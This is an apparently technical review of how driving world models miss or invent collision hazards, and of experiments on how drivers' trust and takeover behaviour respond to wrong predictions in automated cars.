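The researchers watched the crash-free videos from the half-second test and sorted them by why no collision occurred. The most common reason, with both Vista and GEM, was that the ego vehicle left the path they had specified, for example by slowing down or stopping before the conflict. Another common reason was that the gap never closed, either because the other vehicle moved in step with the ego vehicle or because the whole scene froze. These two patterns account for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In the rest, another road user changed speed or direction, or vanished.

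In one recording, a van crosses the ego vehicle's path and the two collide. The van fades away in Vista's video, and the ego vehicle stops in time in GEM's. In another recording, the ego vehicle runs into the car in front. The two cars stay a constant distance apart in Vista's video, and the car in front accelerates away in GEM's.

Videos in which the ego vehicle does not follow its planned path are especially bad for planning. If a planner is evaluating a plan to keep going but receives a video of the car braking, it scores the dangerous plan on the outcome of a safe one.

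The researchers attribute all this to survivorship bias: crashes are rare, and the drivers who record training data resolve most conflicts before they escalate.

### Training on crashes

To correct the bias, the researchers trained the neutral world model on routine city driving from nuScenes and on 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 routine clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. They repeated clips of turns five times because turns made up an eighth of the material. In the final mix, 41 percent of the samples show a crash.

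They also changed the training loss. An ordinary loss gives every part of the picture the same weight, so sky, road and buildings dominate it, although a collision may depend on a small patch of the image. The new loss adds weight wherever there is a road user:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda \sum_i \left(1 + q\,\bar A_i\right)\left(\hat z_i - z_i\right)^2\right]$$

Here $z_i$ is one element of the compressed real video and $\hat z_i$ is the network's reconstruction of it. $\bar A_i$ is large inside boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, $q$ is 1 for frames with such boxes and 0 for others, and $\lambda$ depends on how much noise training has added. The background keeps its weight of 1, which helps preserve the quality of routine scenes.

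The researchers tested the loss separately by prescribing the movements of other road users and checking whether the generated movements matched. With the new loss, the generated movements were closer to the prescribed ones, especially for pedestrians. This test did not measure how much of the 86 percent comes from the loss and how much from the crash videos.

Some of it may come from the path, which gives the network the ego vehicle's position at four later moments, the first about 0.8 seconds after the start. In the half-second test, all four positions lie after the impact. A car that hits something often stops abruptly, and a network trained on thousands of crashes could learn to recognise a crash from the path alone, much as the networks in the previous section inferred other drivers' behaviour from the ego vehicle's future motion. The researchers smoothed the paths, which weakens such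 clues but may not remove them.

A model trained on many crashes might also predict them in ordinary driving. Fifty routine clips were taken from the early parts of videos in the accident collection, so they look like the crash footage but show nothing dangerous yet. The neutral world model predicted a collision in four of them (8 percent), and Vista and GEM in one each. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model predicted a collision in more than one. The neutral model evidently does not predict a crash for all dashcam footage, but the samples are too small to estimate the rates precisely. Four out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 3 to 19 percent, and one out of 100 with a rate of up to about 5 percent.

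### Choosing between two manoeuvres

The researchers next tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They used NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from recorded driving, which scores a planned path from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort. They picked 200 scenes in which one driving network proposed a path scoring above 0.9 and another proposed one scoring below 0.2. Each world model generated a video for each path, and a scoring function chose between the two using criteria similar to NAVSIM's.

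The chosen paths scored 0.637 on average with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral world model. Perfect choices would have scored 0.959. If the good paths average about 0.96 regardless of which scenes a model gets right, Vista led to the right choice in roughly 58 to 66 percent of these deliberately difficult scenes, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the neutral world model did so in roughly 77 to 82 percent. Even the neutral world model would then have led to the failing path in about a fifth of the scenes.

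The researchers also recorded six trials with a van on a controlled route. Someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the van's path, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle and twice with snow on the ground. A human drove the van throughout, at no more than about 4 metres per second. The researchers selected ten moments from each trial, five before the dummy began to cross and five while the driver was braking for it. They had the world models choose between continuing and braking at each moment, and counted a choice as correct if it matched what the driver had done.

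| World model | Correct before the crossing (30 moments) | Correct once the crossing had begun (30 moments) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral world model | 90% | 100% |

All three of the neutral world model's errors were decisions to brake at the last selected moment before the dummy moved. The test counts these as false hazards, though braking might have been reasonable caution. The 100 percent result is weaker evidence than it looks because the five moments from each trial resemble each other, so the effective sample size is closer to six than to thirty. The human had also already seen the danger and reacted at every one of those moments. Still, the possible clue in the accident test cannot explain this result, because a planned path that keeps going contains no trace of a crash.

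The neutral world model could not have driven the van. It needs about 23 seconds on one graphics processor to generate a four-second video, and a car at 100 km/h travels more than 600 metres in that time. Its view is also limited to that of a single front camera. Faster models exist. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports 12.4 frames per second, but at that rate 25 frames take two seconds, which is still too slow for comparing several manoeuvres in a tenth of a second.

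People watched the generated videos in random order, without seeing the models' names, and decided whether each one contained a collision. But identifying a collision in a blurred, low-resolution video is partly a matter of judgement, and misjudging a few clips would change the false collision rates considerably.

### A catalogue of faults

Missed collisions are one of several kinds of fault. Baraldi and colleagues at Huawei and several universities used five video models to generate driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset and sorted the faults into categories. Automated judges then scored the videos from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic.

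| Category | Example of a fault | Scores of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | A truck has an impossible shape | 2.3 to 2.6 |
| Temporal consistency | A car suddenly appears from the back of a truck | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| Traffic adherence | A truck crosses while the traffic light changes from red straight to green | 1.9 to 2.7 |
| Physical conformity | A car changes direction abruptly; traffic lights float in the air | 2.3 to 3.0 |
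| Condition consistency | The video does not match the instruction | 3.1 to 3.2 |

Temporal inconsistencies, such as cars that vanish or appear from nowhere, lead most directly to missed and false hazards. The models also scored worst on temporal consistency. Vista had the lowest scores for physics (2.3) and traffic rules (1.9).

The scores are averages of machine judgements, so they can't be used to work out how often each fault occurs. A model could score 2 because every video is mediocre or because half of them are terrible. Baraldi and colleagues consider human labelling more reliable. They give percentages only for robot control, where one system broke physical constraints in five of eleven tasks (45.5 percent). This result can't be used to estimate fault rates in traffic.

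The high scores for condition consistency need particular caution because the judge compared each video with a text description, which might read "a car drives down a city street". A video in which the ego vehicle brakes instead of following its planned path can still match that description.

The review also covers networks that output driving actions instead of video. When several simulated cars all ran MILE, one such network, two of them collided, and in a different scene one crossed into the oncoming lane.

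### Does the imagined car follow the planned path?

A different method tests whether a generated video follows a planned path. Software reconstructs the camera's movement from the video, and researchers measure how far it departs from the specified path. *ACT-Bench* (2024) did this with 2,286 videos per model and found that Vista followed curves poorly. Later models do better. *BirdDreams* (2026) reports an average error about 35 percent below that of another recent model on two datasets.

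These errors were measured on paths that a human drove. A planner must also reject paths that no sensible driver would take, so the model has to predict what would happen on those too. *ReSim* (2025) compared several models on hazardous paths and found that the models other than ReSim either failed to follow the paths or produced inconsistent scenes. Results on ordinary paths are therefore likely to overstate how well a model follows hazardous ones, where following the path matters most. The accident test supports this, since its most common failure was an ego vehicle that left its path.

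In a generated video, a car may follow the right path but move in a way no real car could. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 video models in a simulator that computes tyre forces and suspension, with five vehicle types, four levels of road grip and manoeuvres including emergency braking. Ten models came within 20 percent of the reference score for following the path. No model reached 92 percent of the reference on a combined score for whether the motion is physically possible and changes correctly with speed and grip. In videos from one model, Epona, the car stayed within the available grip in only 39 percent of frames, compared with 90 percent in the reference videos.

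A planner that relies on such a model may leave only enough distance to stop on a dry road, even when the road is wet. The test may even overstate how well the driving models perform, because they received the true path as input, which already shows how quickly the car slowed down, and because there was no other traffic.

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "action-following" for a different test, in which existing driving software drives in generated worlds. In almost all of the world models, the software collided or drifted off the road. This may be partly because the software was trained on real images, but engineers who test software in such a world would still see failures that are weak evidence of how it behaves on the road.

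A world model can leave out the hazard when engineers use it to replay a near miss. Suppose a car came out of a side street in a recording, and engineers want to know what would have happened if the ego vehicle had braked later. For *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 186 such cases in a simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different ego action to find the correct outcome. On their scale, 0 means that the generated video matches a run without the event, and 1 means that it matches the correct outcome. The world models Vista and DrivingWorld scored 0.38 and 0.31. In examples with a side street, neither model's video showed the emerging car.

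This result is a fair measure of the models' replays but not of their forecasts, because the models saw only images from before the car emerged, and no network can predict that a hidden car is about to appear. When Zhang and colleagues added what the rest of the recording showed, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 without retraining. An engineer who skips this step may conclude that braking later would have been safe, because the car is missing from the replay.

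### Why image-quality scores miss these faults

Developers usually report two other measures, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for single frames and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) for whole clips. Both pass real and generated material through a network that turns each frame or clip into a list of numbers, its features. They then compare the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features over the real collection $r$ and the generated collection $g$:

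$$D = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower distance is better. The formula does not compare a generated video with the real continuation of the same scene, so a model that returned, for each scene, the true video of a different scene would get a perfect score of zero. For the same reason, as *M4World* (2026) points out, neither measure directly shows whether a model follows its control inputs.

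If the real videos show only routine driving, FVD does not penalize a model for being unable to generate a crash. Small objects also have little effect on the score. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high fills 0.6 percent of a frame at the resolution of the accident test. FVD also neglects motion, which it was meant to capture. Zidan and colleagues cite a finding that selecting videos in which nothing moves can halve the score.

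A world model can score well on image quality and still miss most crashes. Vista's FID of 6.9 on nuScenes is the fourth best of the 13 models listed in *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025), yet it predicted only 9 of the 100 crashes. The neutral world model's image scores were similar to Vista's or better, but the two models differed ninefold in detecting collisions. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, DrivingWorld ranked first of 12 for realistic vehicle motion but ninth for visual quality.

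### A thousand false hazards for each real one

The neutral world model's results seem good enough for an automatic brake, with 86 percent of collisions detected and at most 1 percent false collisions on ordinary city driving. But collisions are very rare. Suppose that one in 100,000 prediction windows leads to a real collision. The other 99,999 windows then produce about 1,000 false collisions, and the chance that a predicted collision is real is

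$$\frac{0.86 \times 0.00001}{0.86 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.00086$$

or less than one in a thousand. With windows of four seconds, one after another, the car would brake for nothing every seven minutes or so. And the assumption is generous, because 100,000 such windows add up to only 111 hours. Someone who drove for an hour a day would have three collisions a year.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false collision rate would have to fall to about 9 per million windows. Engineers would need roughly 350,000 routine clips with no false collisions to show with 95 percent confidence that a model achieves this, and the Wisconsin researchers tested 150. The neutral world model takes 23 seconds per clip, so generating the videos would take three months on one processor, and people would then have to review them.

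Requiring several alarms in a row does not reliably filter out false ones, because the same error often persists until the scene changes. If errors in successive windows were independent, three consecutive false collision predictions would occur once in a million triples, and the model would still detect about 64 percent of real collisions. Since they often are not, a raw collision prediction needs confirmation from something that fails in other ways, such as radar, before it can trigger braking.

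False hazard predictions matter less when software uses them to compare manoeuvres than when it uses them to sound an alarm. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) presents a small world model that describes traffic in text and predicts two seconds ahead. On replayed recordings from two California freeways, the model flagged 93 percent of dangerous actions and 10 percent of safe ones. A warning system with that false alarm rate would be useless, but this system only had to choose among five actions. Its simulated car crashed in 2.8 percent of episodes, compared with 48.2 percent when the same decision software had no predictions.

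A much simpler forecast, which assumed that every other vehicle would keep its speed and direction, prevented crashes about as well (1.8 percent, within the margin of error). It flagged 92 percent of dangerous actions but also 17 percent of safe ones. Because it assumed that the car behind would never brake, it often treated slowing down as dangerous, and the simulated car took 3.4 seconds to stop on request instead of 1.8. In this experiment, the learned model raised fewer false alarms than the simple forecast and let the car stop sooner, but it did not measurably reduce crashes.

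### The driver and the cars on sale

No driver supervised a system in any of these tests. The 86 percent figure applies half a second before impact, but drivers need about a second to perceive a danger and react, as Zhang and colleagues note, so even a perfect prediction at that point would come too late to warn the driver. Recordings also cannot show how a driver would respond to a car that brakes for no reason every seven minutes, or to one that keeps going towards a pedestrian after months of driving smoothly.

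The tests also leave out the proprietary models behind cars on sale, such as the NIO World Model and comma.ai's simulator. These may do better than Vista, because their makers have far more data, and a large fleet records some real crashes. But Level 2 driving has a survivorship bias of its own. When the system misses a hazard and the driver steps in, the recording ends without a crash, so the better drivers supervise, the fewer crashes the next version can learn from. A maker could reduce this bias by treating such interventions as possible crashes and working out what would have happened without them, but that requires a world model that can predict a collision.

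## Experiments on how wrong predictions change drivers' trust

Researchers use controlled experiments to study how wrong predictions affect drivers, because recordings cannot show this. They display a car's predictions, or vary how often the car is wrong, and then ask people how much they trust the car. These experiments measure trust but provide only a little evidence about how drivers respond.

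Few of these experiments resemble Level 2 driving. Many participants watched videos at home and imagined riding in a highly automated car. Others sat in a simulator as passengers and could not intervene. Where participants could take over, the car was usually supposed to warn them first. The cars' predictions came from simpler networks, a script or the researchers' own drawings, never from a world model. Even so, the errors resemble missed and false hazards closely enough to give some idea of how people react.

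### Predictions on the windscreen

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) showed 216 people online a video of a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany. The video had up to three layers of graphics, drawn as if the windscreen were a display. One layer coloured the pedestrians, vehicles and signs that the car had detected. Another showed predictions: a symbol above each pedestrian's head for crossing, staying or unsure, and arrows for the paths of other vehicles. The third showed the car's planned path. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations, from no graphics to all three layers. The pedestrian predictions came from a neural network, so some were wrong and some flickered, but the researchers drew the vehicle paths by hand.

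People who saw the predictions had a lower opinion of the car, even though it drove the same way in every version. The last column of the table shows the effect size, commonly measured as the difference divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Rating | Without predictions | With predictions | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 9.89 | 12.40 | 0.48 |
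| The car recognises all pedestrians (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.51 | 0.72 |
| The car recognises all vehicles (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 5.02 | 0.48 |
| The car steers perfectly (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 5.64 | 0.30 |
| Too many graphics (1 to 7) | 2.53 | 4.16 | 0.91 |

The prediction layer had no significant effect on trust, but showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 on a five-point scale, an effect size of 0.43.

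Colley and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of overtrust. People who saw nothing of the car's inner workings had little basis for judging them, yet rated the car as highly as anyone else or higher. On this view, the display corrected an inflated opinion, but the study does not establish that the opinion was inflated because it did not measure how good the car really was. The researchers also suggest that participants compared each prediction with their own guess about the pedestrian, which takes effort, and that a poor impression of the predictions then lowered their opinion of everything else. The lower steering scores fit this explanation, since the steering was the same for everyone.

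In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) first tested 12 ways to display predicted paths in a simulated city, with 280 participants and predictions that were always right. None of them changed trust. They then showed 238 other people nearly seven minutes of real footage. A network predicted where other vehicles would be over the next three seconds, and the display drew each path as a line that changed from blue to red as certainty fell. Showing the car's own planned path in the same way raised trust from 3.41 to 3.71 (effect size 0.31), the opposite of the effect found a year earlier.

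The predicted paths of other vehicles did not significantly change trust, but people who saw them rated the steering higher (5.93 against 5.51 out of 7). In fact, a human had driven the car, and the software had calculated the predictions afterwards. The display had therefore improved people's opinion of steering that no software had done. (The study's abstract also reports that the predictions improved perceived safety, but the tests in its results section found no significant difference.)

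The two effects of the planned path, −0.43 and +0.30 points, differ by about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The setting may have mattered, since the 2022 video showed a crowded city centre and the 2023 video a calmer town. The participants' age may have mattered too, as it averaged 26 in the first study and 36 in the second. Another possible reason is how the errors looked. A smooth coloured line that ends in the wrong place looks more reliable than a symbol that flickers above a pedestrian's head, even if the symbol is right half the time. On the benchmark used to test it, the 2023 network misplaced the end point by an average of 4.2 metres, more than the width of a lane, yet several participants said they were astonished at how well it predicted.

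If people judge predictions by how polished they look, they could place too much trust in world models that render their predictions as realistic video. The tests against recordings showed that a model can score well on image quality and still leave out most crashes. Nobody seems to have tested whether drivers trust a photorealistic prediction more than an equally accurate crude one.

### What drivers learn from uneventful rides

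A driver uses the same Level 2 system every day, so first impressions may fade. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people six eight-minute videos, a morning and an evening commute on each of three days. The display coloured detected road users and put symbols above pedestrians to show whether they were predicted to cross.

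Both layers contained obvious errors. Half the participants left comments, and 10 of those 25 complained about wrong or unstable labels. One said the display had marked a statue as a person. Another said it had missed several people at a bus stop and recognised a moped rider only at the last moment. Trust nevertheless rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, an increase of half a standard deviation.

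Jansen and colleagues conclude that such displays help align people's expectations with the car's real abilities. Their experiment cannot show this, because it had no comparison group without the display. They cite an earlier simulator study in which trust stayed stable over five days without such a display, so repetition alone does not always raise trust. The same software produced the display on all three days, so the rise in trust could be an improvement in calibration only if people had trusted the car too little at the start. Nobody measured how much trust the car deserved.

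Participants saw that the car never had an accident, but this is weak evidence that it was safe. If crashes occur at random at a constant rate, 48 minutes without one are compatible with a rate of nearly four crashes an hour at the 95 percent confidence level. Drivers of a real Level 2 car collect far more hours, but the same reasoning applies to rare dangers, and a minute in which a hazard is missed without consequence looks like any other uneventful minute.

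### Stated trust and willingness to take over

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) varied a car's reliability to test whether trust follows it. In the experiment, 42 students watched short animated clips of a Level 3 car meeting obstacles, red lights and merging traffic. Half the students saw the car succeed in all of the first ten clips, which was meant to induce overtrust. The other half saw it fail in all ten, for instance by driving into a broken-down truck in fog, which was meant to push them towards the opposite extreme. In the next twenty clips, the car failed once, four times or six times, for an accuracy of 95, 80 or 70 percent. Every student went through all three accuracy levels in separate sessions, always starting with the same kind of clips.

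After each of the twenty clips, the students filled in a questionnaire about their trust. Their answers followed accuracy closely. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, works out at 0.78. The first ten clips had no significant effect on these answers. Among students who had just watched ten failures, the average rating rose from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 7 after the first clip of the 95 percent series.

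This looks like quick and accurate calibration, but part of it is simple arithmetic. The questionnaire asked about the clip the students had just seen, including whether the car had made an unsafe judgement. Suppose a success earns a rating of $a$, a failure earns a lower rating $b$, and a share $p$ of the clips are failures. The average rating is then

$$\bar T = a - p\,(a-b)$$

and it falls as failures become more frequent, even if the students learn nothing about the car in general. The students' ratings did in fact drop sharply at each failure and recover at the next success.

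Each clip also paused for nine seconds before the outcome, and the students said whether they would like to take over. After seeing what the car did, they could change their answer. The pattern reversed for these answers, with no significant effect of accuracy but a significant effect of the first ten clips. Students who had started with ten successes gave first answers that agreed with the car's decision more often (partial eta squared of 0.18) and changed their answers less often (0.20). They could report moderate trust in a car that failed six times out of twenty and still let its first ten successes influence their takeover answers.

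If this holds on the road, a smooth first month with a Level 2 system could influence a driver's behaviour long after an update has made the system worse, and a survey might not detect the effect. But the experiment is only suggestive, because choosing an answer during a paused animation is very different from taking the wheel. Every failure also happened in bad weather, so the students could partly guess the outcome from fog or snow.

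*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) points out that filling in questionnaires also interferes with driving, so researchers cannot use them to follow trust continuously during a drive.

### False alarms and misses

If a car brakes whenever the predicted danger exceeds a threshold, lowering that threshold makes it miss fewer real dangers but react to more unreal ones. *Phantom braking in automated vehicles* describes sudden needless braking as a by-product of decisions that favour avoiding accidents, and notes that it may cause rear-end collisions. The effects of both kinds of error on drivers' trust matter when choosing the threshold.

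Research on other kinds of automation long suggested that false alarms do more harm than misses. According to the summary in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people notice and remember false alarms more than misses, find them annoying, and eventually ignore true alarms as well.

*Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) found the opposite in an experiment where 60 drivers aged 20 to 30 each completed six simulated drives of about 18 minutes. The car drove itself at up to 70 km/h and was supposed to ask the driver to take over when an obstacle lay ahead. Each drive contained 15 events, and the car made one, three or six errors (93, 80 or 60 percent correct). The errors in a drive were either all misses, where an obstacle appeared without a warning, or all false alarms,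 where the car asked the driver to take over on an empty road. The drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every event.

At the two lower levels of reliability, 80 and 60 percent, misses reduced drivers' trust significantly more than false alarms did. The gap was wider at 60 percent (partial eta squared of about 0.32, compared with about 0.17 at 80 percent). At both levels, the half of the drivers who also had to search for a letter on a tablet during the drive trusted the car less than the others did.

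After a miss, drivers trusted the system less and took 0.41 seconds longer to respond to the next request to take over. A car at 70 km/h travels eight metres in that time. Chen and Liu suggest that misses left drivers less ready to act. Alternatively, drivers who no longer believed the warnings may have looked for the obstacle themselves before responding. After a false alarm, drivers responded 0.14 seconds faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

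The results do not apply directly to missed and false hazards in a Level 2 car, because every miss in this experiment was obvious. The driver saw an obstacle straight ahead and heard no warning. On the road, drivers do not notice many of the hazards that the system misses.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system produces 20 false hazards and 20 missed hazards a year. The driver notices all the false hazards but only a fifth of the missed ones, or 24 errors in total. An update then raises the braking threshold, which cuts false hazards to 5 but increases missed hazards to 35. The driver now notices only 12 errors, so their trust is likely to rise, even if each noticed miss reduces trust somewhat more than a false alarm does. Yet the system now misses 75% more real hazards. Chen and Liu's experiment included only obvious misses, so it does not show whether drivers come to overtrust a system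 that gives few false alarms but misses real dangers.

Chen and Liu used equal numbers of false alarms and misses, up to one error every three minutes. Real dangers are so rare in traffic that false alarms can easily outnumber misses by a hundred to one, so they could reduce trust more overall even if each one reduces it less than a miss does. The false alarms in the experiment were also spoken and visual requests to take over. A car that brakes hard when there is no hazard, with a lorry close behind, may well reduce trust more than such a request in a simulator.

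In a simulator experiment by Li and colleagues, 30 people repeatedly approached a foggy junction while the car advised them either to brake or to go straight on. This experiment also found higher trust in false-alarm events than in miss events, but the finding adds little because the article describes the two kinds of event inconsistently. One passage puts the pedestrian in the miss events, and another puts the pedestrian in the false-alarm events. Even under the first description, trust might be lower in miss events simply because someone is about to step into the road. A result more relevant to supervision is that people trusted a more reliable system more but were less aware of the situation around them. This is tentative, with only ten participants at each level of reliability, but it is what one would expect if a better system makes drivers pay less attention.

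The reason for false alarms may matter as much as their number. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguished between random alarms that a driver cannot explain and alarms that are unnecessary but understandable because the situation fits the system's criteria for danger. The two kinds affected drivers' trust and their compliance with warnings differently. A world model can produce both kinds. It may wrongly predict that a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will step out, which a driver can understand, or that a shadow is an obstacle, which seems senseless. Reporting a single false-hazard rate hides this difference.

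### How far trust recovers

Trust recovered differently in the clip and simulator experiments. In Ayoub and colleagues' study, ratings rebounded at the first success after a failure. Chen and Liu made the last three events of every drive correct, but trust rose only a little and never returned to the level seen in the more reliable drives.

Much of the difference may come from the questions asked. Ayoub and colleagues asked mainly about the situation the students had just watched, while Chen and Liu asked about trust in the system. A driver can reasonably think that a car handled the last junction well and still remember that it missed an obstacle ten minutes earlier. Three correct events in about three minutes are also very little evidence after several errors, so participants may have been right not to regain all their trust. Neither experiment measured how trust develops over the following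 weeks, which matters most for a car in daily use.

Information about the car may also affect how drivers' trust recovers. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, ran two simulator experiments on trust after takeovers and malfunctions. Colley and colleagues cite the work as evidence that a transparent system can prevent trust from falling after a malfunction. This helps if the system's explanation is correct and the malfunction was harmless. But if the malfunction reveals a weakness that will recur, drivers ought to trust the car less, and an explanation that prevents this leaves them trusting it too much.

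### Should the car show its predictions?

Lee and See recommended in their 2004 review that designers show intermediate results so that people can understand what the automation is doing. For a car with a world model, that would mean displaying some of its predicted futures. If the display showed a cyclist going straight on when she was clearly about to turn, the driver could intervene before the car did anything wrong. But displays can also raise trust without justification, or alarm people over errors that do not matter.

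*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested how people react when a car reveals its errors. Each of 39 participants took three virtual-reality rides, about four minutes long, in a driverless car that explained its driving aloud. On one ride, the explanations were vague and hid any mistakes by calling every car, van and bicycle a "vehicle". On the other two, the explanations were detailed, and 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. For instance, the car might announce a cyclist when a pedestrian was crossing. The errors did not affect the driving, and passengers could not take control.

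| Average response | Vague explanations | Detailed, about 5% wrong | Detailed, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses for feeling confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety was significantly higher on the ride with 50 percent errors than on the rides with 5 percent errors or vague explanations. The wish to take over was significantly higher with 50 percent errors than with vague explanations, but not than with 5 percent errors, so the experiment does not clearly show that more errors make people want to intervene. The study's abstract states that vague explanations led to lower feelings of safety, but the difference from the ride with 5 percent errors was 0.04 points and not significant.

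Keeping small errors off the display may make sense for passengers. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to check that the car was making the right decisions, which spoils a taxi ride. A Level 2 driver, however, should check the system's decisions, because supervising it is the driver's job.

The eye-tracking data are consistent with this. One of the researchers took the same rides, watching the lane ahead and the road users mentioned in the explanations. The team then measured how far each participant's gaze strayed from the researcher's. The average distance was 3.2 on the ride with 50 percent errors, compared with 7.7 on the ride with few errors and 4.4 with vague explanations. Visible errors may have kept people's eyes on the traffic, but this evidence is only suggestive because each ride followed a different route and the reference gaze came from one person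 who knew what was coming.

A display can make drivers uncomfortable and still make them safer, and average trust does not distinguish these effects. Colley and colleagues describe two experiments from 2013. In one, drivers saw a simple face-like symbol when the automation reached its limits. In the other, they saw bars showing how certain the automation was. Drivers took over earlier or faster in both experiments, but their trust rose with the symbol and fell with the bars.

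To show that a display improves trust calibration, an experiment would need a good and a poor system, each with and without the display. If $T$ is average trust, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = \left(T_{\text{good}} - T_{\text{poor}}\right)_{\text{display}} - \left(T_{\text{good}} - T_{\text{poor}}\right)_{\text{no display}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the display helps people tell the good system from the poor one. A display that raises or lowers trust equally in both systems has a $\Delta$ of zero. The studies of windscreen displays each used a single level of reliability, so they cannot estimate $\Delta$. Colley and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 article that evaluating calibration would require comparing different levels of capability. Omeiza and colleagues came closer by testing detailed explanations at two error rates, but they tested only one version of the vague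 explanations. In *I Feel Safe with the Prediction*, Graichen and Graichen (2024) ask how users feel about different levels of prediction accuracy, which bears on whether people can tell a good system from a poor one.

Even if $\Delta$ has a good value, a supervising driver might not find a particular error in time. Missed hazards are harder to find because the driver must notice that something is absent from the display. Some of Jansen's participants spotted the unmarked people at the bus stop, but they were watching a video with nothing else to do. A missed hazard in a world model's prediction is even harder to spot, because a pedestrian may be marked correctly on the display while the prediction of what they will do is wrong. To notice this, drivers must make their own prediction and compare it with the model's. Colley and colleagues suspected that this effort caused the higher workload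 in their 2022 study.

The display also has to show the predictions that guide the car, which openpilot's lane lines do not. The experiments have a similar limitation, because no wrong prediction in these display studies changed how the car drove. Participants who learned to ignore the errors were therefore right to do so. But in a car that plans with a world model, a wrong prediction on the screen may cause the manoeuvre that follows a second later.

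## Experiments on whether supervising drivers catch the error

Researchers test whether supervising drivers can correct a car in time by staging a failure and recording when they steer or brake. These experiments cover the last two of the five stages, the driver's response and the outcome. Most simulate Level 2 driving, and some simulate more automated cars that ask the driver to take over. In every experiment, a person hidden in the vehicle, a recording or a script controlled the car, rather than a world model. The driver still faces much the same situation as after a missed hazard, because the car keeps going and gives no warning.

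### Drivers who watched the object and hit it

For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments at Volvo. After the drivers had used highly reliable assistance for half an hour, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. In two of the experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 19 to 39 percent.

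Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed video of those 76 drives. The drivers could first see the object from a crest, 206 metres and about 11 seconds away. The car in front then hid it until roughly three seconds, or 60 metres, before they reached it. Their own car, travelling at up to 70 km/h, did not brake or warn them. The researchers had told all the drivers beforehand that the system had limits and that objects in the lane required the driver to act, and 60 of the 76 had received classroom training.

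Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but expects the car to handle it. After the drive, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. The typical driver had shown surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object. Yet about a third of those who crashed never touched the steering wheel, about half never started to steer, and none braked.

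Nearly the same share of drivers hit the stationary car (8 of 30) as hit the garbage bag (13 of 46), which suggests that drivers didn't choose to run over the bag because it was fairly harmless. All but one of the 30 drivers facing the car steered, so at least seven of the eight who hit it started steering too late.

All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust that the car would handle the situation. Another 26 drivers reported low trust. High-trust drivers typically started to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. But the researchers asked about trust only afterwards, and crashing may have changed drivers' answers.

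Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers constantly predict how fast an object ahead will grow in their field of view, and that they tolerate faster growth when they expect the car to brake. They cite an earlier experiment in which adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe distance, failed without warning. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic.

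### How long a driver can wait

A driver who expects the car to brake will wait to see whether it does. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead, it covers 20.8 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and another 13.8 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. It therefore needs 34.6 metres to stop. The remaining 5.4 metres give the driver about 0.4 seconds to wait. A driver who waits a full second hits the obstacle at 39 km/h.

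In general, for a distance $d$, speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and deceleration $b$, the time a driver can wait is

$$t_{\text{wait}} = \frac{d}{v} - t_r - \frac{v}{2b}$$

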